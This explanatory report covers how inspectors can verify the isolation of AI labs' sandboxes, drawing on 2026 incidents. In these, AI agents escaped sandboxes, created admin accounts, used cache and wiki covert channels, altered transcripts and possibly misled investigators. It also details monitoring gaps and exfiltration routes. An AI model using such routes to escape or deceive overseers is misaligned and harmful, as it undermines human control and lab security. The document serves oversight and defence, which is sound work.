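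A wrong setting is easier to find, because an attempt to connect will usually reveal it. But the attempt has to use the right kind of traffic. A test that only tries to open web pages could miss a gap in DNS filtering.

Anthropic blamed both the misconfiguration and a "misunderstanding" with Irregular, but did not explain what each company had understood. An inspector could ask the two companies separately who was responsible for closing the connection and who had checked that it was closed. If each named the other, the inspector would have found the problem without examining any computers.

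### What OpenAI changed

On 20 July OpenAI cut its research sandboxes off from the package server, and it later removed the server from that environment. It also blocked ExploitGym. By 23 July it had reported that every workload involving that family of research models was shut down, but on 29 July staff found and shut down one more version. OpenAI paused some training for two weeks, according to Fortune (2026).

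The new design puts high-risk code inside virtual machines and limits its network access at two independent layers, so that one broken control should not open a route out. OpenAI also added controls to stop a compromised system from changing its own network boundary. On 19 July, agents with stolen credentials had created new internet-facing connections in OpenAI's cloud, so a network diagram that was accurate that morning would have been wrong by the evening.

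After the September incident, OpenAI went further. *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* (Campbell, 2026) reported the new policy on 23 October. One of OpenAI's security engineers had complained that every time he posted online, five to ten people would ask why the company did not simply disconnect its models. Models need practice at searching and using websites, so OpenAI stored a large collection of web pages for them to browse instead.

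OpenAI then had its strongest models attack the new arrangement. *Securing our frontier model training environment* reports that the models escaped from hardened virtual machines, found new paths to the internet and communicated between tasks that were meant to be isolated. Two agents exchanged messages through a processor's cache, the small, fast memory that programs on the same chip share. This is the kind of covert channel Lampson described. When OpenAI began monitoring for it, the agents switched to shared storage.

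A lab that publishes the holes it found is more believable than one that reports a clean test. Finding holes also makes it hard to claim that none remain, and OpenAI doesn't claim this. 凤凰网 reports that the company admitted that even several layers of isolation cannot guarantee that the boundary will hold against more capable models.

An inspector would still need to find out what the new policy covers. It applies to frontier models in training, but OpenAI's August plan let some other research workloads fetch live web pages with case-by-case approval. Someone also has to add new pages to the stored collection, so data still crosses the boundary in at least one direction.

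In response to the failed shutdown, OpenAI built a central system that can stop any research model's output. OpenAI's *Control Room* gives a limit of 35 seconds from the decision to intervene, and output also stops if the system breaks down. The decision may take much longer, because the August rules give responders to the most severe alerts 30 minutes to show that an alert is false before they are expected to pause the activity. If monitoring takes 15 minutes, as it did in September, an agent could have about 46 minutes on the internet. That is much better than in July, when more than five hours passed between the alert and the first attempts to stop the evaluation, but it is not much less than the hour or so that the package Mythos 5 published was online.

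OpenAI now also thinks labs should have to produce structured safety documents before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* models these documents on the evidence-based arguments used in aviation and nuclear power, but treats that standard as a goal.

### What Anthropic and its partners changed

Anthropic admitted that it had largely relied on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. It has since built a classifier that monitors for escape attempts and unexpected internet access. If the classifier detects either, it blocks the command before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic also moved its riskiest internal cybersecurity tests to stronger sandboxes. A review of recent internal evaluations found no case of a model breaking out of its sandbox tooling to reach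 outside systems. It did find misconfigurations that models had used, but none had led to a compromise outside the sandbox.

Outside testers of unreleased models with reduced cybersecurity safeguards now get rules for their test environments. By default, the sandbox may connect only to the service that runs the model, and someone must verify this before every evaluation. Testers should also confirm that each task can be solved, and have the model try to escape under close supervision, ideally inside a second sandbox. They should tell the model in the prompt not to use the internet, rather than tell it that it has no access, because a model that believes it is offline may mistake real systems for simulated ones, as Claude did.

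Verification before every evaluation is meant to prevent the kind of fault that occurred at Irregular. But the rules do not require anyone independent to do it, so the company that made a mistake in the settings could also check them. An inspector can ask for the result of the check for a particular run, with the date and a list of the machines it covered. Irregular has paused the affected evaluations, added safeguards and begun writing a paper on containment for other testers.

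## What documents, site visits and network tests can show

A lab will probably offer an inspector its documents first, because they already exist and reading them doesn't disrupt anyone's work. Stronger evidence takes more effort, because someone has to export settings from equipment in use, trace cables through a building or try to send a message out of a sandbox.

### Policies and certificates

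An inspector can learn from a written policy what the lab intends, but the policy can be wrong about the actual setup even when the lab believes it. Anthropic, for example, mistakenly told Claude in a prompt that the machines at Irregular were offline.

Certificates add an outside auditor. Technology companies most often show their customers SOC 2 and ISO 27001. An accounting firm issues a SOC 2 report under rules from the AICPA, the American accountants' institute. The company's management first describes its system and asserts that the description is fair and the controls are suitable, and the accountant then gives an opinion on both points (Journal of Accountancy, 2011). A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on one date. A Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over several months, and AICPA's *Illustrative SOC 2® Report with Illustrative System Description* (2023) includes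 the auditor's tests and their results.

The company therefore decides what the auditor looks at. If management describes only the service that sells access to the model, a favourable opinion does not cover the research cluster. Management can also leave subcontractors' services out of the description, which accountants call the carve-out method, according to an AICPA comparison published by the U.S. Department of Labor (2022). An accurate carve-out report on Anthropic could still have missed the open connection at Irregular.

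ISO 27001 is an international standard for managing information security. To get the certificate, a company shows a certification body that it has a working process for identifying risks, choosing controls and reviewing them. An inspector should ask for the certificate's stated scope and the statement of applicability, which lists the controls the company uses and its reasons for omitting others.

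OpenAI's *Product compliance status* (2026) shows which of three audit programmes cover each of eight enterprise products. Anthropic lists its SOC 2 and ISO 27001 credentials on a page about commercial products such as its API, the service through which other companies' software uses Claude. These lists help a customer who wants to know whether uploaded documents are safe. An inspector interested in weights or sandboxes would have to ask whether any of the audits covered them. The most useful answer would be a full Type 2 report that covers those systems by name, includes the subcontractors and lists the faults the auditor found.

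Several parties could falsify a certificate. In March 2026, IANS Research's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* reported that an anonymous whistleblower had accused Delve, a start-up that automates compliance work, of fabricating SOC 2 and ISO 27001 evidence and sending customers to audit firms that rubber-stamped the results. Corporate Compliance Insights reports a further allegation, based on a leaked spreadsheet, that 493 of 494 SOC 2 reports were nearly identical. Delve denies the claims. It says that it does not issue reports, that independent auditors are responsible for the opinions, and that the allegedly pre-filled evidence consisted of standard templates.

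An inspector can guard against a dishonest certificate by calling the auditor and asking about one control from the report. The auditor should be able to say which machine was tested, on what day, and what the tester saw. But even an honest certificate covers only the rules it was issued under, and the CIA network from which the Vault 7 tools were stolen had met all of its own rules.

### Diagrams and equipment lists

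A network diagram shows which systems connect and where the lab believes its boundary lies. The inspector should ask for a diagram with a date and an author, and a list of every device with its serial number, location and network ports. Most servers contain a second, much smaller computer with its own network port, which administrators use to restart the server remotely. A diagram of the main network may leave out these smaller computers and their connections.

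Auditors check an equipment list in both directions. They pick ten entries and find the machines, then pick ten machines in the room and look for them on the list. Only the second check can reveal undeclared equipment. The list should also match records that other people keep for other reasons, such as purchase orders.

A network diagram is easy to falsify, but an honest mistake is more likely. At the Davis-Besse nuclear plant, the IT staff and the engineers each knew things about the network that the other group did not. An inspector can ask two such teams to sketch the boundary separately, then ask about every line that appears in only one sketch.

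Government assessors found that network separation was rarer than people assumed. In May 2011, Sean McGurk of the US Department of Homeland Security told a U.S. House of Representatives subcommittee that hundreds of assessments at private companies had never found an operations network, the kind that runs machinery, fully separate from the company's business network. Assessors found an average of 11 direct connections between the two, and as many as 250 in extreme cases.

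These figures are 15 years old and come from industrial companies, some of which ran equipment 10 to 30 years old. McGurk did not say how the department chose the companies or how many of the connections they already knew about. So we can't use his average to estimate how many connections an AI lab has in 2026, but it is still a good reason to count connections on site when a diagram shows none.

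### Firewall and cloud settings

Exported settings are better evidence than a diagram because the equipment uses them. A firewall's rules specify which addresses may contact which others, and with what kinds of traffic. A lab that rents computers in a cloud has similar rules there, along with settings that control private links to other networks and who may change the rules or links. The inspector should watch an administrator export the complete set, since a screenshot can omit an important rule.

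The best sign of isolation is a final rule that blocks all traffic not expressly allowed, preceded by a short list of exceptions, each with an owner and a reason. Anthropic says it has set its computing clusters to block all outbound traffic by default. If an engineer forgets a rule under this arrangement, something stops working and somebody complains, whereas if traffic is allowed by default, a forgotten rule leaves a connection open and nobody has any reason to complain.

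An export of settings has to match the run being inspected. At OpenAI, the settings varied with the dataset or workload. Some sandboxes were meant to have no internet access, and others had limited browsing or package downloads. The inspector should therefore choose the runs, preferably after they have started.

Network rules can also work as intended and still leave an indirect route to the internet. On 9 July 2026, one of OpenAI's agents gained full control of the virtual machine around its sandbox and tried to reach the internet. According to OpenAI's technical report, the outbound network controls blocked the attempt. The agent then got online through the package server. An inspector reading the sandbox's rules that evening would have found a working block on direct access.

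An administrator could tighten a rule before the export and loosen it afterwards. The inspector can make this harder by requesting a second export at an unannounced time and comparing both with the history of changes. That history should show who approved each change, although approvers can stop paying close attention. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (2026) reports that users of the company's coding agent approved about 93 percent of permission requests, and that the more requests they saw, the less attention they paid to each. Engineers who approve firewall changes may be more careful, which an inspector can check by asking to see the last few changes they refused.

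### Cables and ports

Faking a building's physical layout requires moving equipment, which takes longer than editing a setting and usually involves more people. An inspector on site can start where cables enter the building, because there are far fewer cables there than in the server rooms. Each cable should match a contract, a bill and a line on the diagram. A technician can then confirm where a cable goes by sending a test signal down it while a colleague watches the other end.

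Inside, the inspector looks for open ports and anything with an antenna. The draft SL5 standard bans wireless devices, cameras and microphones from Red Zones, the areas where a lab may store or process protected information. Thiergart and colleagues want equipment there to use only cables, with its wireless parts removed or disabled. Removal is better evidence than disabling, because a setting that disables a part can be changed later.

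Thiergart and colleagues also require a protected distribution system for traffic that leaves a Red Zone from a weight enclave. This is a cable route built so that people can't easily reach the cable, or will be noticed if they do. US rules for secret facilities require such protection only for unencrypted traffic, but the draft extends it to encrypted traffic. An inspector can walk the whole route between neighbouring buildings, but not a line from San Francisco to a data centre in another state, where the evidence is limited to the encryption devices at each end.

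Tracing a cable does not show what travels along it. One cable can carry several networks that only software separates, so two systems that look separate on a diagram may share a wire. Tracing is nearly useless in a commercial cloud, where the provider's cables serve many customers and settings separate one customer from another. Tracing also can't detect a device that somebody has altered internally. For critical hardware, the draft calls for X-rays, material analysis and electrical tests before first use and periodically afterwards, but few visiting inspectors could do these themselves.

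A lab that knows when inspectors are coming can unplug a cable for the visit and reconnect it the next day, unless seals or cameras cover the rack in the meantime.

### One-way gateways

A data diode, the simplest kind of one-way gateway, sends data through an optical fibre with a light source at one end and only a light detector at the other. The receiving side has nothing to transmit with, so malware there cannot send data back through the fibre, even if it controls all the software on that side.

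Computers normally confirm what they receive and request anything that got lost, which they can't do over a one-way link. A one-way gateway therefore has a computer on each side. The one on the sending side accepts the data and returns the expected confirmations, and the one on the receiving side passes the data to its destination. Since the receiving side can't request a repeat, the gateway sends extra data for repairing errors.

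Nuclear power is the best-known user. In 2009 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission issued a rule requiring plants to protect digital systems that matter for safety, security and emergency response. Its 2010 guidance, Regulatory Guide 5.71, describes a plant with five levels of protection. Data may flow outward from the two most protected levels, but not back in. Plants wrote their arrangements into security plans that became conditions of their licences. They had until the end of 2012 to put their most important systems behind a one-way device or an air gap, and the regulator then sent inspectors to check. The inspectors read the plan, choose a sample of equipment, interview staff and examine the equipment in person.

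A firewall may have hundreds of rules, which an administrator can change from a desk. An inspector checking a diode needs to establish that the device matches its label, that it points the right way and that no other cable joins the two sides. The first two checks might take an hour, including an attempt to send harmless data backwards. Finding other connections takes longer. McGurk's assessors found 11 on average, and the consultant's line at Davis-Besse would have bypassed a diode just as it bypassed the firewall.

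A nuclear plant uses diodes to let readings out and keep commands from getting in, because the main fear is sabotage. An AI lab protecting its weights would mostly need diodes in the opposite direction, so that code and data can enter but the weights can't leave. A diode installed as in a nuclear plant would stop an attacker from sending in commands but would leave a fast route out for the weights.

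The SL5 draft caps outgoing data instead of forbidding it because a model is of little use if its answers can't leave. Diodes suit narrower jobs, such as loading training data or software packages. Two diodes facing opposite ways make a two-way connection, however the vendor describes them.

### Boundary tests

A boundary test is an authorised attempt, from inside an isolated system, to reach something outside it. For a sandbox, the test should start from a real run with the agent's own permissions. The 2026 incidents showed that it should also cover the practice targets and other kinds of traffic besides web pages.

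Two precautions make the result much more believable. The inspector can run the same test from a computer that is definitely online, so that a broken test isn't mistaken for a sealed sandbox. The inspector can also send the test messages to a computer outside the lab that the lab does not control. If a message arrives there, the inspector knows it got out without relying on the lab's records.

In a good result, every attempt fails and the lab's monitoring detects it. The lab could still prepare a better-isolated sandbox for the visit, so the inspector should choose a run already in progress to test. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose four levels of assurance for audits of AI companies. They consider the top two not yet feasible, and only the highest would let an auditor rule out significant deception by the company.

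Testers can also use the model itself to test the isolation. Anthropic asks its outside testers to run supervised escape attempts, in which the model first looks for weaknesses in the sandbox's configuration and must stop and report if it gets out. Anthropic recommends doing this at length, because an evaluation may consist of thousands of runs. If a model would escape in one run out of 1,000, ten trial runs have a 99 percent chance of missing it, and it takes about 3,000 runs to have a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one escape.

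Anthropic's own incidents were rarer than that. Six of the 141,006 runs it reviewed broke into real systems, or about one in 23,500. A simple connection attempt would have revealed the fault at Irregular much faster than waiting for a model to misbehave.

### Authorised attack exercises

In a red-team exercise, the lab gives a skilled team written permission to behave like a real intruder for several weeks. The lab also gives the team a goal, such as getting a dummy file the size of the model out of the building, and a contact who can stop the exercise at any time. Since January 2025, European Union law has required financial firms selected by their regulators to undergo such exercises on live systems at least every three years.

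A red-team exercise is the strongest test of the isolation's present state because the team can combine weaknesses that look minor on their own. It also tests people, for instance whether the night shift acts on an alarm. The inspector should ask for the rules the team worked under, its original report, and proof that someone retested each repair. A report with no findings deserves some suspicion, and a report is more convincing if it describes how far the team got, what stopped it and how soon anyone noticed.

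The lab can easily influence the result of a network test by putting its weakest systems out of bounds or by warning the defenders, and only the first will appear in the test's rules. Giving the inspector a say in the targets and dates reduces both risks. The testers' skill remains a limit, since a dozen people working for a month are not a fair stand-in for the state operation that the SL5 draft assumes.

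### Worked example: a sandbox that can reach only a package server

If a lab tells an inspector that its test sandbox can reach only a package server, the claim is probably incomplete, because the sandbox also needs a connection to the model, which usually runs elsewhere. The inspector should ask how that connection works. Anthropic's rules for outside testers require the model's access keys to be kept outside the sandbox, where an agent cannot get them.

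The inspector can then work through the following questions. The lab's staff would carry out the tests, or watch them, under written permission.

| Question | Records to ask for | Authorised test |
|---|---|---|
| Can the sandbox reach anything else? | Network settings exported for this particular run | Try outside and internal addresses from every machine in the exercise |
| What can the package server reach? | Its own outbound rules; the addresses it contacted in a recent week | Repeat the same attempts from the package server |
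| How do new packages arrive? | The list of approved sources and who approves additions | Watch staff add one |
| Can an agent leave anything on the server? | The permissions of the login that sandboxes use | Try to save a harmless note, then look for it from another sandbox |
| Who else uses the server? | A list of every system that connects to it | Compare the list with the connections open at that moment |
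| Who controls it? | All accounts, with creation dates and creators | Match each account to an employee or a known program |
| Could the server change its own network limits? | The cloud permissions it holds | Have staff request a harmless change using only those permissions |
| Would anyone notice? | The alert rules and the duty rota | Make one forbidden request and time the response |

The most important question is what the package server can reach. OpenAI now uses the term "transitive" for paths that pass through a permitted system to a forbidden destination. At OpenAI, testing only from the sandbox would have missed the path through the package server. A test from the server would have reached the internet immediately and shown the inspector that only the server's software kept the agents off it.

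OpenAI's account also shows why the other questions matter. Some of its workloads also had a web cache, a service that fetched internet pages under central controls. On 26 May, agents in an unrelated workload used it to reach the internet, found six exposed login tokens and set up a relay on Hugging Face's site. An inspector who had heard only about the package server would not have known to check the web cache.

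When responders cleaned up the package server on 20 July, they removed 22 administrator accounts that models had created and disabled 311 storage areas that agents had used for messages. Inspectors who matched the accounts to employees would have found the intruders without knowing how they had broken in. The note-saving test needs to cover unusual places to leave messages, because agents began putting them in folder names after OpenAI restricted the kinds of requests they could make.

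A shared server can also carry software from a sandbox to other systems. From 9 July, agents replaced a trusted item in the server's storage with their own software. OpenAI found no evidence that any other workload had run it, but any that did would have run an agent's code outside that agent's sandbox.

The lab could make the claim much easier to check by removing the server's outside connection. Staff would choose a set of packages and send them in through a one-way gateway, or carry them in on a drive. The inspector could then confirm with a cable trace that the server reaches nothing outside. Agents would have to do without any package the staff had not anticipated. Security updates would also arrive later, so the lab would need an update schedule that the inspector could see.

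### How long a passed test stays valid

After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI wrote that it is "not enough to establish security guarantees and invariants once". (An invariant is a property that should always hold, such as "no sandbox can reach the internet".) Its reasons were that people make mistakes, that several unrelated changes over days or weeks can combine to open a gap, and that an engineer may alter a system without realising that security depends on it. Brundage and colleagues similarly warn that an audit's conclusion can become misleading "within days or weeks". They want each finding to state the conditions it depends on and to lapse automatically when any of them changes.

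A passed test can also become outdated even if the system hasn't changed. On 19 July OpenAI's agents took control of an underlying machine using a flaw in its operating system, Linux, that had only recently become public. Even a thorough test could have missed the flaw before then. New models can also make a test outdated, because a sandbox that contained one model may not contain a more capable one months later.

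A test result should include its date, the machines it covered, their software versions and a fingerprint of the settings, which is a short code computed from them that changes if anyone alters even one rule. On a later visit, the inspector can recompute the fingerprint in minutes. If it differs, the lab has to explain what changed and repeat the affected tests. Connection attempts are quick enough to run before every evaluation, but an attack exercise that takes weeks makes more sense after a major redesign or at fixed intervals.

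OpenAI plans to automate much of this. It is adding programs that regularly check whether controls work, and it wants its own models to attack its research environment continuously. Because the lab would run these checks on itself, an inspector needs a way to test them. With management's permission, the inspector could have one engineer open a connection to a single harmless address that the inspector owns, without telling other staff, and measure how long the automated tests take to report it.

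## What logs and traces of past activity can show

A boundary test shows only whether a sandbox is sealed while the test is running. To find out whether it stayed sealed over the previous three months, an inspector needs records that computers wrote during those months. Labs usually have several kinds of these records already, because their engineers use them to trace faults.

### What the records contain

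For each connection, a flow log lists the two addresses, the start and end times and the number of bytes sent each way, but none of the content. The scan of about 9,000 targets from Irregular's test environment would have added thousands of lines with outside addresses. To check whether model weights have been taken, an inspector can add up the bytes that left in a month and compare the total with the lab's egress limit. A slow leak is hard to spot this way. At RAND's example rate of about 890 bits per second, less than 300 megabytes would leave in a month, which could easily go unnoticed on a busy network.

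A DNS server can log every name that a program looks up through it. The log shows which outside sites the program tried to find, even if a firewall then blocked the connection. It would have been a good log to read first after OpenAI's incident of 20 September.

An access log for weights records each time a person or program opened a weight file. Most entries are routine, because servers load the weights whenever they start. The inspector can match each entry to a server start or an approved copy, then ask about any that don't match.

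An agent's transcript contains its commands, the results it got back and often its reasoning, so it may show why the agent acted as well as what it did. The fifth kind of record comes from a network tap, a device that copies the traffic on a cable.

| Record | What writes it | Who could alter it | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flow log | Routers, firewalls or a cloud service | Network administrators, or an intruder with their rights | Content; where a permitted server sends data next |
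| Name-lookup log | The DNS server | The same people | Connections straight to a numerical address |
| Weight access log | The storage system | Storage administrators | Copies from the memory of a running server |
| Agent transcript | The software that runs the agent | Research staff, and sometimes the agent | Background activity; anything lost when a sandbox resets |
| Tap capture | A device on the cable | Whoever controls the tap | Other cables; the content of encrypted traffic |

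An empty log may mean that nothing happened or that logging was off. The inspector can tell the two apart by having staff make a harmless connection during one visit and asking to see the matching log entry at the next.

### Why it matters who keeps the record

An administrator who copies the weights may also have permission to edit the access log, and an intruder who takes over the administrator's account gets the same permission. A log stored on the inspected system is therefore least reliable when someone has taken control of that system, which is when an inspector most needs it.

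This problem came up in the Hugging Face case. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes a six-day visit to OpenAI by two staff members of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Their evidence included a copy of the messages that agents had left for one another on the package server. OpenAI made the copy on 20 July, after agents had gained administrator rights on the cluster that ran the server. METR thought it unlikely that the agents had changed the messages but could not rule it out. A tap on the server's internet connection would have kept a separate copy of the outside traffic, whatever rights the agents had on the server.

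The lab also chooses which records to hand over. OpenAI set the dates the investigators could examine and had the right to redact non-public information from their report. It first gave them about 285 transcripts, which it had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they pointed out gaps, it supplied 1,196 transcripts, some of which they already had, from a simpler and broader search.

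To measure how complete the new set was, the investigators then picked 100 messages at random and searched the transcripts for the action that had written each one. They estimated that they had a bit over 90 percent of the agents' activity on the message board. An inspector can check a lab's flow log against its transcripts in the same way, picking connections from the log and looking for the commands that made them, then picking commands and looking for the connections. The records won't match perfectly even if the lab is honest. Most of the transcripts at OpenAI lacked some activity, partly because sandboxes had reset. But if a whole evening is missing from one record and present in the other, the lab should be able to explain why.

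### How many runs an inspector would have to read

Anthropic's 141,006 runs included six break-in runs, or about 4.3 in 100,000. An inspector who read 1,000 of the runs at random would have had about a 96 percent chance of missing all six.

At that rate, the inspector would need to read roughly 70,000 runs to have a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one bad one. If the runs all came from Anthropic's 141,006, about 55,000 would be enough, because the inspector would never draw the same run twice. A small random sample with no bad runs is therefore very weak evidence that rare events did not happen.

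This calculation concerns runs in which a model did harm. The open connection itself must have been far more common, since any run on the misconfigured machines could presumably have used it. One direct test would have found it. So it makes more sense to sample environments than runs. The inspector can list every environment the lab used in the period, test those that still exist, and check the flow logs of the others for outside addresses. Four of the six bad runs came from a single scenario, which is another reason to spread the sample across scenarios.

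Software can read all the records, which is presumably how Anthropic found all three incidents within a day. The runs at OpenAI were harder to analyse because most transcripts were very long, often many millions of tokens. METR and Redwood used about $400,000 of computing credits on roughly 1,300 transcripts and the message board, and had to leave much of the reading to AI agents. Those agents made mistakes that the investigators did not catch for some time. One overlooked a large amount of data, and another reported nonexistent differences between two datasets. The model doing the reading, GPT-5.6 Sol, had also taken part in the attack, and METR could not rule out that it had misled them.

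A lab can also find the relevant log entry and do too little about it, as OpenAI did with the alert of 27 June. An inspector should therefore ask what the lab decided after each alert and who made those decisions.

### Transcripts that agents had altered

METR and Redwood evaluated transcripts and found that agents had altered parts of about 7 percent of them, though every alteration the two groups noticed was a small and obvious test.

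The agents in this set had all been involved with the message board, so the figure does not apply to AI test runs in general. Even so, if an agent may have gained control of the machine it was working on, its transcript alone can't establish what it did there. The inspector needs a second record that the agent could not reach, such as a flow log from a separate firewall, and should trust the transcript only where the two agree.

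The investigators looked for subtler changes and found none. They admitted that sufficiently good tampering might be undetectable, but thought that if it had happened, they would also have seen some mediocre attempts. This argument is reasonable, but it will get weaker as models become more capable.

### Logs that nobody can rewrite unnoticed

Some of OpenAI's agents found that they could edit log files inside their own sandboxes, but concluded that this would achieve little because the authoritative copy was elsewhere. Keeping a separate copy also works against human intruders. A lab can send each log entry, as soon as a computer writes it, to a second system that the computer's administrators cannot log in to.

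An append-only log is stronger evidence, because people can add entries but can't change or delete old ones. Commonly, each entry includes a fingerprint of the one before. If somebody edits a line from March, its fingerprint changes, and so does every fingerprint after it. An inspector who receives the latest fingerprint at the end of each day can detect any later rewriting. The lab can send these fingerprints without revealing anything in the log itself. Each is typically 32 bytes, so a year of daily ones comes to about 12 kilobytes.

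A chain of fingerprints protects a log entry only after the computer has written it. A compromised computer can write a false entry or leave one out, and the chain will still be intact. With daily fingerprints, an intruder also has up to a day to remove traces from the log, and more frequent fingerprints shorten that time. An intruder might also stop the logging, so the system should write a line every minute, even when nothing is happening, to make any gap noticeable.

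Fingerprints are also useless once the lab has deleted the log they refer to. Full copies of network traffic are expensive to keep, since a line running at 1 gigabit per second fills about 32 terabytes in three days. Until May 2026, US rules required federal civilian agencies with the most advanced logging to keep full traffic captures for 72 hours, according to Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*. The government has since replaced this requirement with a risk-based rule.

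A 72-hour retention period would have been far too short in 2026, when Anthropic's open connection went unnoticed for about three months and OpenAI took 54 days to stop its agents. Flow logs are much smaller than full captures, so a lab can reasonably keep them for a year or more. An inspector who visits every six months should insist on at least six months of logs.

### A tap that the lab does not control

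An inspector who reads an ordinary log has to trust the computer that wrote it. A tap avoids this by copying the traffic from the cable. The simplest kind for optical fibre is a splitter, in which two glass cores touch and some of the light passes into a second fibre. A splitter has no software to attack, and both the lab and the inspectors can examine it under a microscope.

Network taps, which copy traffic, are ordinary equipment. Deutsche Börse used 60 devices in Frankfurt to copy and timestamp the traffic on its exchange network, and telecoms companies use taps for lawful interception. But the traffic copied at an AI lab contains customers' questions and trade secrets, which the lab won't want to give an inspector, especially a foreign one.

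Cankaya, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposes a way around this for agreements between rival states. The tap calculates fingerprints of the traffic and sends only those to the inspector, while the lab keeps the traffic itself. Weeks or months later, the inspector picks some fingerprints at random, and the lab has to put the matching data into a sealed set of computers inside its own building. These computers check that the data fits the fingerprints, repeat the AI computation that supposedly produced it, and release a short verdict that both sides can see. The lab can't know which fingerprints the inspector will pick, so to cheat it would have to falsify everything convincingly.

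If the data is missing or does not match its fingerprint, the lab has failed the check. If the repeated computation gives a different result, an investigation has to establish whether the cause was a lie or a technical fault. Cankaya wants the two sides to agree on the procedure beforehand, because an agreement could collapse if the inspector treated every glitch as a violation. A lab that could blame every discrepancy on a glitch, however, could hide real violations.

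The proposal is a working draft, and its unsolved problems include how to install the taps securely and how to power them. Researchers also don't know how much of a data centre's outgoing traffic could be explained by incoming requests. Cankaya hopes to keep the cost below 10 percent of the cost of the monitored hardware, and ideally below 1 percent.

Even a perfect tap covers only its own cable, so someone still has to confirm that there are no other cables and guard the tap after it is installed. A domestic auditor with a smaller budget could use a splitter on the sandbox's outside line and a locked box that stores flow records, which would be much better than relying on the lab's own logs.

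### Checking a model's answers by running it again

An attacker who controls a lab's server could hide pieces of the model's weights in the answers it sends to customers, and those answers would still read normally. A flow log would show only the usual customer traffic.

*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) describes a check for model weights being smuggled out. A model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It calculates a probability for every possible next token, and the choice among them depends on a random number. The random numbers are generated from a starting value called the seed, so anyone with the same model, question and seed can repeat the calculation and should get the same answer.

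The match is not exact in practice, because computers round numbers slightly differently from one run to the next. In the experiments, this meant that more than one choice was possible for about 2 percent of tokens. A thief can hide data undetected only in those tokens, because an unexpected choice anywhere else stands out when a separate server repeats the calculation.

Rinberg and colleagues tested the check on four open models with 3 to 30 billion weights, using 500 prompts and answers of up to 500 tokens. On the largest model, the check cut the information a thief could hide to less than 0.5 percent, with a false alarm rate below 1 percent. That makes theft at least 200 times slower, so stealing a 1-terabyte model from a service that sends out a terabyte a day would take more than 200 days instead of about one.

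This is a worst-case limit, and a real thief would probably get less through. But the thief may need only a sixteenth of the file, as when RAND's two savings are combined, which would cut the 200 days to about 13. Rinberg and colleagues also leave open whether a thief could find prompts that produce more of the ambiguous places.

The checking server needs only a modest amount of computing, because it checks a random sample of answers and passes each one through the model once, which takes less computing than writing it did. A terabyte a day is about 500 million messages of 2 kilobytes each. If 1 percent of them carried hidden data, a sample of 0.02 percent would contain about 1,000 of those. Random sampling works much better here than it did for Anthropic's test runs, because somebody stealing a large file has to tamper with many messages.

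The method also requires an append-only log of every question, answer and seed, and a checking server that the attacker has not compromised. The attacker must not be able to predict or influence which answers get checked. Every outgoing answer must belong to a recorded question, and the attacker must have no other way to send data out, such as through variations in timing. Even then, the method would miss a model trained to output its own weights, because repeating the calculation would produce the same answer.

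Rinberg and colleagues, one of whom works at Anthropic, designed this check for a lab defending itself. An outside inspector would want some control over it, such as supplying the random numbers that select the sample. With the lab's permission, the inspector could also insert a few altered answers and count how many the check finds.

### Evidence that outsiders found

Some of the most useful records of 2026 were on computers unrelated to the labs. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the company detected the intrusion largely with AI tools that sorted through its security data. The company later reconstructed about 17,600 of the agents' actions from logs the agents had left on a sandbox elsewhere.

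OpenAI connected the case to its own agents almost by accident. The software developer Simon Willison, in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, writes that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 20 July to ask it to cancel some stolen credentials. Hugging Face replied that it had already done so, and OpenAI realised that both companies were investigating the same break-in.

*Nobody's monitoring caught OpenAI's German wiki breakout* (Stan, 2026) describes another case, which outside researchers found in late August without a tip-off or access to OpenAI's systems. Sydney Von Arx, who runs the AI safety non-profit Nightingale, and Cormac Slade Byrd were searching the web for signs of unauthorised agents. They worked out what sort of site such agents could use and came across DSEWiki, a nearly abandoned German wiki for programmers. With two colleagues, they documented about 18,000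 posts in a report on 4 September. The agents had been sharing answers to a timed research test.

These agents were allowed to read the internet, but OpenAI had tried to stop them from posting, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI blocked its agents from posting*. A flow log would have recorded their visits to the wiki without showing that they were writing there. Still, thousands of visits to a dormant German site might have drawn someone's attention.

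A volunteer moderator had noticed the posts on 2 June and deleted them as spam. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*, gives this date and reports that agents made about 13,000 edits in the week from 16 June. The moderator kept deleting about 100 pages a day, while the agents created about 400. Deleting the pages was sensible moderation, but it removed much of the evidence.

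Working out who ran the agents was harder than finding the posts. ICTbusiness' *OpenAI Agents Utilize Dormant German Wiki as Coordination Hub* reports that about 98.5 percent of the edits came from Microsoft's Azure cloud, which OpenAI often uses, but so do many other companies. According to *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki*, the agents had given themselves 3,700 different names, so the names didn't help in counting them. *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI settled the question on 5 September by confirming the incident, and promised a framework for disclosing such events.

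Addresses linked to OpenAI first appeared in the wiki's server log the day before the posting stopped on 22 June, according to The Next Web. If they belonged to employees who were looking at the wiki, somebody at OpenAI knew about it more than ten weeks before the public did. An inspector could ask OpenAI whose addresses they were, and OpenAI could not edit the wiki's log before answering.

Other people soon found more sites. *OpenAI's rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say* (Nolan, 2026) describes a public statistics page at Vanderbilt University that had recorded tens of thousands of requests for a single news address. The requests included the agents' queries to an FBI crime database and one user's access key. Nobody at the university had set out to monitor AI agents. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) reports that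 by 10 September a volunteer group had traced likely agent activity to at least 14 sites, including a school chemistry wiki. Much of this lacked independent confirmation, and the volunteers could not link most of the sites to any company.

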